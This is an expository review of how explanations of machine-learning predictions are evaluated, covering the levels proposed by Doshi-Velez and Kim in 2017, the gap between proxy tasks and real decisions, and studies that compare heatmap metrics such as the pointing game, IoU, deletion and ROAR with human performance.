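# From Proxy Tasks to Decision Outcomes in Evaluating AI Explanations

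## How explanations are tested, and the three levels proposed in 2017

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for a model's output. A model here is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a breast scan, and predicts something about it, such as whether the applicant will default or the lump is malignant. A training algorithm, not a developer, fits the prediction rule to past cases, and in many of the most accurate models the rule consists of so many numbers that nobody can read it. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations per picture.

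An explanation is information that accompanies a prediction and is supposed to show why the model made it. People use explanations for different purposes. A loan officer or a doctor has to decide a single case, an engineer looks for faults in the model, a lawyer looks for signs of discrimination, and a rejected loan applicant looks for grounds to contest the decision. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue that a doctor diagnosing one patient needs quite different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. Most of the experiments in the following sections concern people in the doctor's position, who are given a prediction and have to make a decision.

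### What an explanation looks like

The most common kind of explanation is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature, word or pixel a score for its influence on the prediction. For a loan, it might be a bar chart with a long bar beside "late payments" and a short one beside "age of accounts". For an image, researchers draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Gilpin and colleagues describe several ways of computing the scores. One is to cover up each part of the input in turn and record how much the output changes. Another is to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. A third method, called LIME, generates many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that holds only near the original input.

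There is no obvious way to divide credit among features that interact, even though the scores look like measurements. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in the conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a bookseller whose profit is the product of three quantities. Over a year, the quantities rise from 4 to 5, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, so profit rises by 28, from 12 to 40. Changing one quantity at a time, with the others at their old values, raises profit by 3, 12 and 4, which add up to 19. The remaining 9 arises only when the quantities change together. An attribution method has to assign that 9 to one or more of the quantities or leave it out, and two reasonable methods can assign it differently.

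An explanation can also consist of *similar examples*, past cases that the model places close to the present one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a doctor who learns that the model classed a biopsied tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours. Software finds such examples by comparing the network's intermediate values for the new case with those for stored cases and selecting the nearest. The method appeals partly because doctors already argue from case studies. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that the data may contain no good representative of the present case, and that people may generalise too far from the examples.

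If a model is simple enough, its developers can show *the rules of the model itself* instead of a separate explanation. Murdoch and colleagues cite a model, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It reached competitive accuracy with seven if-then statements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should always build models of this sort for serious decisions, because explaining an unreadable model after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice. But models quickly become harder to read as rules are added. In their tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez had the audience trace an input through a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and clap or stomp according to the answer. The trees grew from three questions to about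 twenty, and the presenters then asked whether anyone could state the overall logic. Lipton concludes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. Its inputs are those Lipton lists for commercial credit scores: average account age, debt ratio, number of late payments and number of accounts in good standing. For one applicant, the model predicts default. The loan officer sees this prediction with a bar chart in which late payments have by far the longest bar.

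*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. A programmer can check the chart's faithfulness without involving the officer, for instance by deleting the late payments from the application and seeing whether the output flips.

To test whether the officer can predict the model's output from charts like this one, a researcher shows her an application and its chart, hides the output, and asks her what it was.

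A loan officer's *decision outcome* is how good her own decision is, in accuracy, cost or time, when a researcher measures it against the true state of the world. To test whether she lends more wisely, the researcher needs applications where it is known whether the applicant repaid, because repayment is now the standard.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same chart. A chart with forty small bars may be perfectly faithful and still leave the officer with no idea what the model will do next. A chart that attributes the model's decisions to late payments when the model relies on postcode is unfaithful, but she may still predict the model quite well from it if people in certain postcodes also tend to pay late. She may know exactly how the model behaves (for example, that it turns down everyone with a debt ratio above some threshold) and still not know whether a particular applicant,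 who has just started a better job, will repay. And a chart with no information might improve her decisions if it slowed her down enough to make her reread the file.

The distance between predicting a model and deciding well is a matter of arithmetic. Say the model is right about 80 applicants in every 100. An officer who always follows it is right about 80, and so is one who has learned to predict its output perfectly and then adopts that output as her own decision. To do better she has to depart from the model, and to do so on more of the 20 wrong predictions than of the 80 right ones. With a yes-or-no decision her score is

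80 + (wrong predictions she overrides) − (right predictions she overrides).

If she overrides 8 of the wrong predictions and 5 of the right ones, she scores 83. Following the other 12 wrong predictions is *overreliance*. She needs an explanation to help her tell the wrong predictions from the right ones.

Even then, the chart may have contributed little to the 83, because officers also override models that come with no explanation. If the same officer, seeing only the predictions, would have overridden 7 wrong ones and 5 right ones, she would have scored 82, and the chart would have added only one point. It is therefore important to include a *model-only condition*, a comparison group that sees the prediction without an explanation. Comparing officers who have both the model and the chart with officers who have neither would count any effect of the prediction alone as an effect of the explanation.

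### Incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field, including their own earlier papers, relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", although Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the previous five years. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in one application and concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few terms, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Neither approach let researchers compare two methods or tell whether a method that worked in one application would work in another.

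Doshi-Velez and Kim ask when explanations are needed before asking how to test them. Ad servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision-avoidance systems run without human intervention, and people accept this either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. The need for explanation comes from what they call *incompleteness* in the formal statement of the problem, meaning that something important is missing from what the training algorithm optimises or from what the developers test.

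They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it, whereas an unstated consideration produces a bias of unknown size. A lender may want a "fair" classifier but be unable to define fairness completely enough for a computer, or may protect certain groups and miss a bias it hadn't considered. A clinic may optimise for cholesterol control and forget that patients do not always take their pills. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex machine might fail, and a scientist who hopes to learn something new from a model cannot specify in advance what that would be. Goals such as privacy and accuracy may also conflict to an extent that only becomes clear case by case. In all these situations, an explanation is one way to show a person the gap so they can judge what to do about it.

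The standard example is a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. Murdoch and colleagues recount how researchers fitted it to 14,199 patients, using a type of model that shows the effect of each feature as a separate curve. The researchers found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have given those patients lower priority. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, since they had also received the extra care. Finding it required a person who knew some medicine and could see the curve.

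If people need explanations because a formula left something out, a formula for testing the quality of explanations may leave something out too.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one. The table applies the resulting levels to the bank's model.

| Level | Participants | Task | With the bank's model |
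|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or a close part of it | Loan officers decide on old applications, and the researcher counts how many decisions were right |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers see an application and a chart, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed score | Software counts the bars in the chart, or deletes the top-scored feature and records how far the output moves |

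*Application-grounded evaluation* measures an explanation by its effect on the task, such as whether it helps doctors diagnose better or helps users find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. Domain experts do the exact task, or a shorter or partial version to save time and widen the pool of volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim take the approach from research on human-computer interaction, where researchers judge a homework-hint system by students' later test results. They warn that such experiments are hard to do well, but regard them as strong evidence because they directly test what the system is for. They ask for an ambitious baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. They do not mention the model-only condition, which later experimenters relied on.

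*Human-grounded evaluation* keeps what Doshi-Velez and Kim call the essence of the application and drops the rest. Lay participants can do it, which makes it cheaper, and the researcher can control things that vary in real work, such as time pressure. The difficulty is to decide what the participants should do once the real goal has gone. The paper suggests three tests:

- In *binary forced choice*, participants see two explanations and pick the one they find better.
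- In *forward simulation*, they see an input and an explanation, and say what the model's output will be.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, an explanation and an output, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. With the loan, they might have to say how far the debt ratio must fall before the model predicts repayment.

Forced choice records participants' preferences, so their answers cannot be wrong. In the two simulation tests, the model's behaviour determines which answers are correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim intend this because they want to measure the explanation alone, whether or not the prediction it accompanies is correct. As a result, forward simulation and decision scoring reward the same answer when the bank's model is right about an applicant, but opposite answers when it is wrong. If the model predicts that a reliable borrower will default,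 a volunteer who answers "default" has predicted the model's output correctly, but a loan officer who gives the same answer has turned away a good customer. Wrong predictions are the cases in which a person could improve on the model, so a forward-simulation score is least informative about decisions where there is most room to improve them. An explanation can also score well by revealing the output. If every long bar in the chart points towards "default", a volunteer can predict the output without having learned anything about how the model works.

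*Functionally grounded evaluation* involves no participants. The researcher chooses a formal definition of a good explanation and computes an *automatic score* for how well a method meets it. One example in the paper is sparsity, the use of few features, on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to follow. Automatic scores are attractive because experiments with people take time and money and usually need approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that these scores are most appropriate once somebody has validated the class of models or the measure of simplicity, for example in human-grounded experiments. In one use they describe, a researcher shows that a new algorithm makes an interpretable class of models more accurate, after earlier experiments have shown that people can interpret that class. In the other, a researcher shows that a method gives sparser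 results than its rivals, after earlier experiments have shown that sparsity is desirable.

The condition does not apply when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is broad, because nearly every new method is immature when its inventors publish it. The paper's closing advice is even more permissive. It says that the "claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation", so a contribution to a particular application needs an experiment in that application or a closely related one, while someone who only claims to optimise a model class better can use automatic scores. This is a sensible rule for authors, but it also means that researchers can publish many technical improvements to a method, each properly evaluated at its own level, before anyone finds out whether the method helps a user such as a loan officer.

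In the tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez drew the levels on a line from low cost and low validity to high cost and high validity. They asked whether an explanation with 5 units would save more patients than one with 10. A sparsity score ranks the shorter explanation first without any evidence that it would save more patients. They also acknowledged that evaluation at the high-validity end is real but expensive, and that one team's results there are hard to compare with another's.

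### The matrix and the open questions

The proposed way to connect the levels is a table with one row for each real task and one column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people perform that task with that method. For example, one cell might show how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under thirty.

A full table would tell the bank which method to buy. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to get there with a partly filled one, by the technique that film services use to guess a viewer's rating of a film from the ratings of other viewers. Write *M* for the table. Matrix factorisation looks for a short list of numbers *u* for each task and another, *v*, for each method, such that the cell for task *i* and method *j* is roughly

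*M<sub>ij</sub>* ≈ *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*,

the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The positions in these lists are *latent dimensions*, hidden properties that tasks and methods share. One of them might turn out to reflect time pressure: tasks with a high value reward methods that people can take in at a glance. With 20 tasks and 10 methods there are 200 cells, each of them a study with real users. Two latent dimensions need only 60 numbers, two for each task and two for each method, so in principle a researcher could estimate the lists from a fraction of the studies and predict the remaining cells.

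Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at what the dimensions might be. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, what the problem statement leaves out and how serious the omission is, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Methods may differ in their "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. These can be raw measurements, meaningful concepts or whole examples, and methods may vary in how many they use and how they combine them. An emergency doctor and a social media moderator might then need similar explanations, because each makes a quick decision about a single case, while a biologist with a large dataset and a week to study it would need something else.

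To fill the cells, they proposed shared collections of test problems linked to experts who had agreed to take part. In one such collection, the model's input would be a patient's record, and the clinician would know some things that were not in it. In another, the model's outputs would have to help a lawyer with lending discrimination cases. The clinical design matters for decision outcomes because a person with information missing from the model's input has a reason to override the model, and so a chance of doing better than the model alone.

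Because the cells are expensive, the paper suggests testing the guesses about dimensions in human-grounded experiments with simulated tasks. This is economical, and slightly circular. Results on simulated tasks can reveal what matters in real ones only if the two go together, and that is one of the things the matrix was supposed to establish. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the missing connections as open problems, one for each pair of levels:

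- Which automatic scores are best for which real applications?
- What must the designer of a simplified task preserve, if it is to keep the essence of the real one?
- What should researchers take into account when they use results from people to choose automatic scores?

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the earlier version that Doshi-Velez and Kim released in February 2017, contains the same three levels and the same agenda. The experiments in the following sections are attempts to answer the agenda's questions, whether or not the experimenters saw them that way. To test directly whether results at one level predict results at another, a study has to measure several explanation methods at both levels and check whether they rank in the same order. If a study compares only two methods and the two measures are unrelated, the rankings will still agree half the time. With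 four methods there are 24 possible orders, so a complete match by chance is unlikely. The answer may also differ from task to task, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim asked which scores suit which applications instead of looking for one score that suits them all.

### Which other schemes counted task performance

The idea of measuring users' decisions predates Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy by at least half a year. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, presented a planned programme on explainable AI to prospective contractors. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list five groups of measures: user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, trust, and, for extra credit, the user's ability to correct the system. They put whether the explanation improves the user's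 decision under task performance, and predicting what the system will do (forward simulation) under the mental model.

Gunning and Aha described the programme in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, when eleven teams were building systems for it. They concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insist that explanations must be assessed by how they aid human users. Their evaluation plan includes a condition in which users work with the same system without explanations (the model-only condition) and another in which they work with the best available conventional system, which offers no explanations. The first comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, and the second shows whether the explainable system as a whole is worth having, since a model built to be explainable may predict less well.

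Gunning and Aha also print a diagram of how explanation is supposed to work, drawn up by a team of psychologists in the programme. In the diagram, an explanation revises the user's mental model, and a better mental model improves task performance and leads to appropriate trust. If both steps hold, testing the mental model through forward simulation is a reasonable and easier substitute for testing performance. The programme planned to test satisfaction, understanding and performance separately rather than assume that both steps hold.

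Murdoch and colleagues use a looser sense of task performance. They judge an interpretation by *predictive accuracy* (does the model fit the world), *descriptive accuracy* (does the interpretation capture what the model learned, which is close to faithfulness) and *relevancy* (does it give a particular audience insight into a chosen problem). They consider solving a real problem with the method the strongest proof of relevancy. In their example, genetics researchers used an interpretation method to pick out gene interactions worth testing in the laboratory. They rank studies with human participants second, calling them vital but noting that the participants are often crowd workers recruited online, not the method's intended audience. They also observe that it is easy to invent new forms of explanation that solve nobody's problem. However, the genetics example does not involve anyone making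 a decision with a prediction on the screen, and the scheme has no separate category for how well someone like a loan officer makes such decisions.

Writing in 2016, Lipton discusses decision-making among other purposes but proposes no measure of task performance. He says that a model is sometimes meant to give useful information to a human decision-maker, and he compares a bare prediction to an adviser who, when a student asks where to publish, just names one conference. His best-known contribution to testing is the term *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This is stricter than forward simulation, in which participants may reach the right output by any route, including a rough impression from a heatmap. Simulatability is also a property of the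 model, whereas forward simulation yields a score for a group of people. For explanations added after the fact, Lipton asks researchers to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. He leaves the choice of objective to them, but warns that a system designed to satisfy its users may give plausible but misleading explanations.

Gilpin and colleagues share that worry, and it shapes their scheme. They distinguish interpretability, which depends on whether people can understand a description, from completeness, which depends on whether the description is accurate and lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. People tend to rate simple explanations higher, so researchers who rely on ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The survey lists four kinds of evaluation. Researchers can compare an explanation with the original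 model. They can check it on what the survey calls a substitute task, for example by comparing a heatmap with the slow but thorough method of covering each part of the image in turn. They can plant a bias in a model and see whether the explanation reveals it. Or they can ask people to judge whether the explanation is reasonable, or to use it to predict the model's behaviour or find its biases. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have counted finding a bias as a real task for an auditor, but none of the four kinds has a user make the decision that the prediction was meant to support.

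By 2019, DARPA treated task performance as a separate category, as did Doshi-Velez and Kim. Murdoch and colleagues included it as problems solved, and the other two schemes went no further than understanding of the model.

### Two meanings of "proxy task"

The term "proxy task" has changed its meaning since 2017, which can confuse readers who compare early and later papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim headed their account of functionally grounded evaluation "No humans, proxy tasks". The proxy was a formal property, such as sparsity, used in place of human judgement. They called tests with people on easier material "simplified tasks" and placed them at the human-grounded level. A year later, Gilpin and colleagues summarised the taxonomy and grouped "proxy or simplified tasks" under the level without human subjects.

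By 2020, a proxy task meant one that people did in place of the real task. The typical example was forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output instead of making the decision. The 2017 paper had classed forward simulation as human-grounded. A 2020 experiment with pictures of food plates tested the same explanations on both a proxy task and the real decision. Some later writers use "proxy" more broadly. An AIhub article about matching conference papers to reviewers describes a preliminary study with "proxy tasks and users", in which the participants were also substitutes for the real users.

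The following sections keep to the later usage, which has prevailed in the experiments that matter most here. A *proxy task* is a task that researchers give people in place of the decision the explanation is meant to support. The most common is forward simulation. A measure that a computer calculates without participants is an *automatic score*, even where Doshi-Velez and Kim would have called it a proxy.

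## Image heatmaps: automatic scores compared with human performance

One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's open problems is which automatic scores predict success in which applications. Heatmaps on photographs are a natural place to look for an answer, because researchers have proposed many ways of drawing them and have mostly defended them with automatic scores. Some scores compare the heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object. Others measure how the classifier's output changes when the highlighted pixels are deleted.

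### Comparing a heatmap with a human-drawn box

ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and annotators have drawn boxes around the objects in many of them. In the *pointing game*, a program checks whether the hottest pixel of a heatmap lies inside the object's box. A method's score is the percentage of pictures in which the pixel lies inside the box.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) takes the whole highlighted area into account. The program keeps only the pixels above some threshold and computes

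IoU = (area inside both the highlighted region and the box) / (area inside at least one of them).

A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. *Weakly supervised localisation* makes this a pass-or-fail test. The program draws its own box around the highlighted region, and the heatmap passes if the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5.

In a hypothetical picture divided into 10 by 10 squares, a box 5 squares wide and 6 high surrounds a dog. The heatmap highlights a block of 4 by 4 squares around the dog's head, and 9 of these 16 squares lie inside the box. The block and the box together cover 30 + 16 − 9 = 37 squares, so the IoU is 9/37, or about 0.24, and the heatmap fails the localisation test. The same heatmap is a hit in the pointing game if its hottest square is one of the 9. With a lower threshold for highlighting, the region might grow to 6 by 7 squares and include the whole box, which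 would raise the IoU to 30/42, or about 0.71, and the heatmap would pass the localisation test.

None of this arithmetic involves the classifier. If the classifier recognises the breed by the head, a map of the head is correct even if it scores 0.24. If it recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate map may miss the dog entirely. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a linear model of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution is its value times a weight. The exact explanation scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every class. All classes gained equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was still exact, but its score fell to 0%. The example is contrived, since a contribution shared equally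 by all classes doesn't affect which one the model chooses, but it shows that a low score can result from an odd model as easily as from a bad explanation.

### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

A *deletion* score is meant to measure faithfulness. The program replaces pixels with a neutral value such as grey, starting with the hottest, and records the classifier's confidence in its original label at each step. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels have been replaced. The area under this curve is 0.3. A lower area is better, because removing pixels that mattered should make the confidence drop sharply early on. *Pixel flipping* is a similar method, and *insertion* reverses the process by restoring pixels to a blank picture.

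A picture full of grey holes resembles nothing in the training data, so a classifier's confidence in its original label can drop for reasons unrelated to the importance of the missing pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), reproduces a photograph of a flatworm that a classifier labels "crossword puzzle" when scattered patches are greyed out. When Wang and Wang applied pixel flipping to a standard ImageNet classifier, random deletion at first lowered its confidence faster than deletion guided by Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used heatmap methods. Random deletion leaves isolated holes, whereas Grad-CAM-guided deletion removes one connected patch.

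Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the problem by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the hottest pixels in each picture, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times over, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
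4. Repeat for other shares, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after random removal.

The retrained networks have learned from images with missing pixels, so the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.53%. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. On photographs, the basic heatmap methods they tested did no better than random removal, and only two techniques that combine many noisy heatmaps clearly beat it.

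A weakness of ROAR, which its inventors acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap was meant to explain. If two regions carry the same information and the original network used only one, deleting that region may not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, because the retrained network can learn to use the other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 paper, warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone, since the structure of the data affects the results independently of the model and the explanation.

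Researchers still use the older scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares attribution methods using the pointing game and pixel flipping, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports results for the pointing game, deletion and insertion.

### Checking a classifier's labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared bounding-box scores with human performance. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. The true category determined the correct answer, so their accuracy is a decision outcome, though nothing was at stake.

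Of the 320 lay users, 161 worked on ImageNet and 159 on Stanford Dogs, a subset with 120 breeds. Each user worked in one condition and answered 30 scored questions. The model-only group saw only the classifier's confidence. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the classifier, from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that keeps confidence in the label highest. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate network that highlights whatever object stands out and has no access to the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted category that the classifier placed nearest to the new image.

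| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Stanford Dogs, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap of the standout object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people performed better with the nearest examples than with Grad-CAM or the standout-object map, a statistically significant difference, while the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people performed significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the nearest examples than with confidence alone.

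These percentages come from a deliberately hard test. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, with pixels altered imperceptibly to make the classifier fail. Because two-thirds of the labels were wrong, a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full datasets. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people with confidence alone 84.79%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77%. Heatmaps thus improved accuracy by as much as four points over confidence alone. But one of the heatmaps that beat the rule by six to eight points was the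 standout-object map, which contained no information about the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped people by pointing to the main object rather than by giving a reason for the label. On dogs, where few participants had knowledge of their own to add, the groups with confidence alone or with heatmaps did worse than the rule's 81.14%, and only the group with nearest examples did better, at 82.88%.

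The researchers repeated the test with 11 machine learning experts. The six who had nearest examples averaged 76.67%, and the five who had Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. No experts worked with confidence alone, so this comparison cannot show whether either explanation helped.

Nguyen and colleagues took 150 correctly labelled pictures from each dataset and computed the three box scores for each picture's Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. They then correlated these scores with the accuracy of the people who had seen the heatmaps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation accounts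 for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. People often judged correctly with heatmaps that hardly overlapped the object.

Three features of the calculation affect how much this proves. First, it excludes mislabelled pictures. This is reasonable, because the annotators' boxes mark the true category and so provide no target for a heatmap that explains a wrong label. But when every label is correct, the right answer is always "yes", and accuracy is just the share of people who accepted the label. The correlations therefore show whether well-placed heatmaps made people more willing to accept correct labels, but not whether the heatmaps helped them catch wrong ones.

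The accuracy for a single picture is also very rough. About 32 people per condition gave 30 answers each, spread over 450 pictures, or about two answers per picture. If the true accuracies varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, having only two answers per picture would shrink any correlation by more than a third. The observed 0.22 might then correspond to a real value of about 0.35, which is still modest but not negligible.

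Finally, each correlation was calculated across pictures within a single method. A developer usually wants to know which method to adopt, and a score that is useless for picking out good heatmaps could still show which method is better on average. The calculation included only two methods, too few to tell whether the scores can do this.

### Predicting the classifier's labels

A larger experiment covered more methods and tested a deletion score instead of box scores. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants for three scenarios:

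- *Husky or wolf.* The researchers trained a classifier on biased pictures so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to work out the bias.
- *Leaves.* The classifier distinguished two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by leaf shape. Participants had to discover its strategy.
- *Foxes.* An ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to understand its failures.

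Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. They went through this cycle three times. Depending on the condition, the study pictures came with a heatmap from one of six attribution methods, an uninformative control map, or no map. The test pictures had no heatmaps, so no heatmap could reveal the label.

The measure is a ratio. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's label for a new picture *x*, *ψ<sub>K</sub>*(*x*) for the prediction of a participant who has studied *K* pictures with heatmaps, and *ψ<sub>0</sub>*(*x*) for that of a participant who has studied the same pictures without them. Then

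Utility-*K* = P[*ψ<sub>K</sub>*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)] / P[*ψ<sub>0</sub>*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)].

A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. In the husky scenario, participants who had studied five pictures with Grad-CAM predicted 77.6% of the labels correctly, compared with 55.7% without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. After ten and fifteen pictures, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.34. Grad-CAM's overall Utility score, which summarises the three ratios, was 1.34. Bold figures mark the methods that did significantly better than no heatmap.

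| Heatmap during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Despite its name, Utility measures how well people predict the classifier's labels, which is a proxy task. In the husky scenario, Colin and colleagues made half of these labels wrong so that participants who relied on their own knowledge would do badly. Someone who recognised every animal and ignored the classifier would have scored about 50%, but would have made no mistakes in a test like Nguyen's, where participants judge whether the label is right. The experiment therefore compares automatic scores with people's understanding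 of a model, and does not show whether either is associated with better decisions.

The researchers measured faithfulness with the deletion score, inverted so that higher was better, and plotted it against Utility for each method and scenario. They found no pattern to explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes. In the other two scenarios, some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful, and the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative.

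The plot has only 18 points, and many of them carry little information. No method helped on the foxes, and on the leaves five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13, too close for any automatic score to rank them reliably. Most of the evidence comes from the six points in the husky scenario. It casts doubt on a strong positive relationship but does little to establish a negative one.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image influenced the classifier but not what about that part mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered is little use if both species have similar ears. Their evidence is that Utility was lower where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The idea is plausible, but with only three scenarios, almost any difference between the fox scenario and the husky and leaf scenarios would produce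 a similar correlation.

### Newer classifiers and later experiments

Both experiments used ResNet or Inception classifiers, which vision researchers have since largely replaced with transformers trained on far more data. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give some reason to doubt that explanations of the newer models would be easier to use. They extracted individual visual features from six transformers and showed each feature to participants through example pictures and heatmaps. Participants then had to click where the feature would appear in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a conventionally trained model and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of the same size class. A model's accuracy on other tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. The experiment did not involve decisions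 or compare automatic scores, so it cannot show that the earlier correlations would recur.

The closest repeat of the original comparison is *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* by Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025). They gave 166 participants heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences back through the network, and asked them, among other things, to estimate the classifier's accuracy. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's estimates most, but Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Some individual scores correlated with understanding, though often in a direction that made little sense. With only three methods, the one with the best scores could easily differ from the most helpful one by chance. Still, the result agrees with the earlier ones, and the study covers measures of robustness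 and complexity as well as faithfulness and localisation.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to these findings. It points out that studies of this kind compare methods that differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, and that the methods' automatic scores are often close together. The other differences could easily hide a real effect of faithfulness. People can also recognise objects in photographs without the heatmap.

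Their own experiment varied only how correct the heatmaps were. Each of 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to a single peak or dip. Random ups and downs of similar size hid this feature from anyone who did not know where to look. The heatmaps overlapped the right stretch of the graph by 100, 85, 70 or 55% and otherwise looked the same. After 20 practice graphs, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps and 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5% at the lower levels, compared with 50% for guessing.

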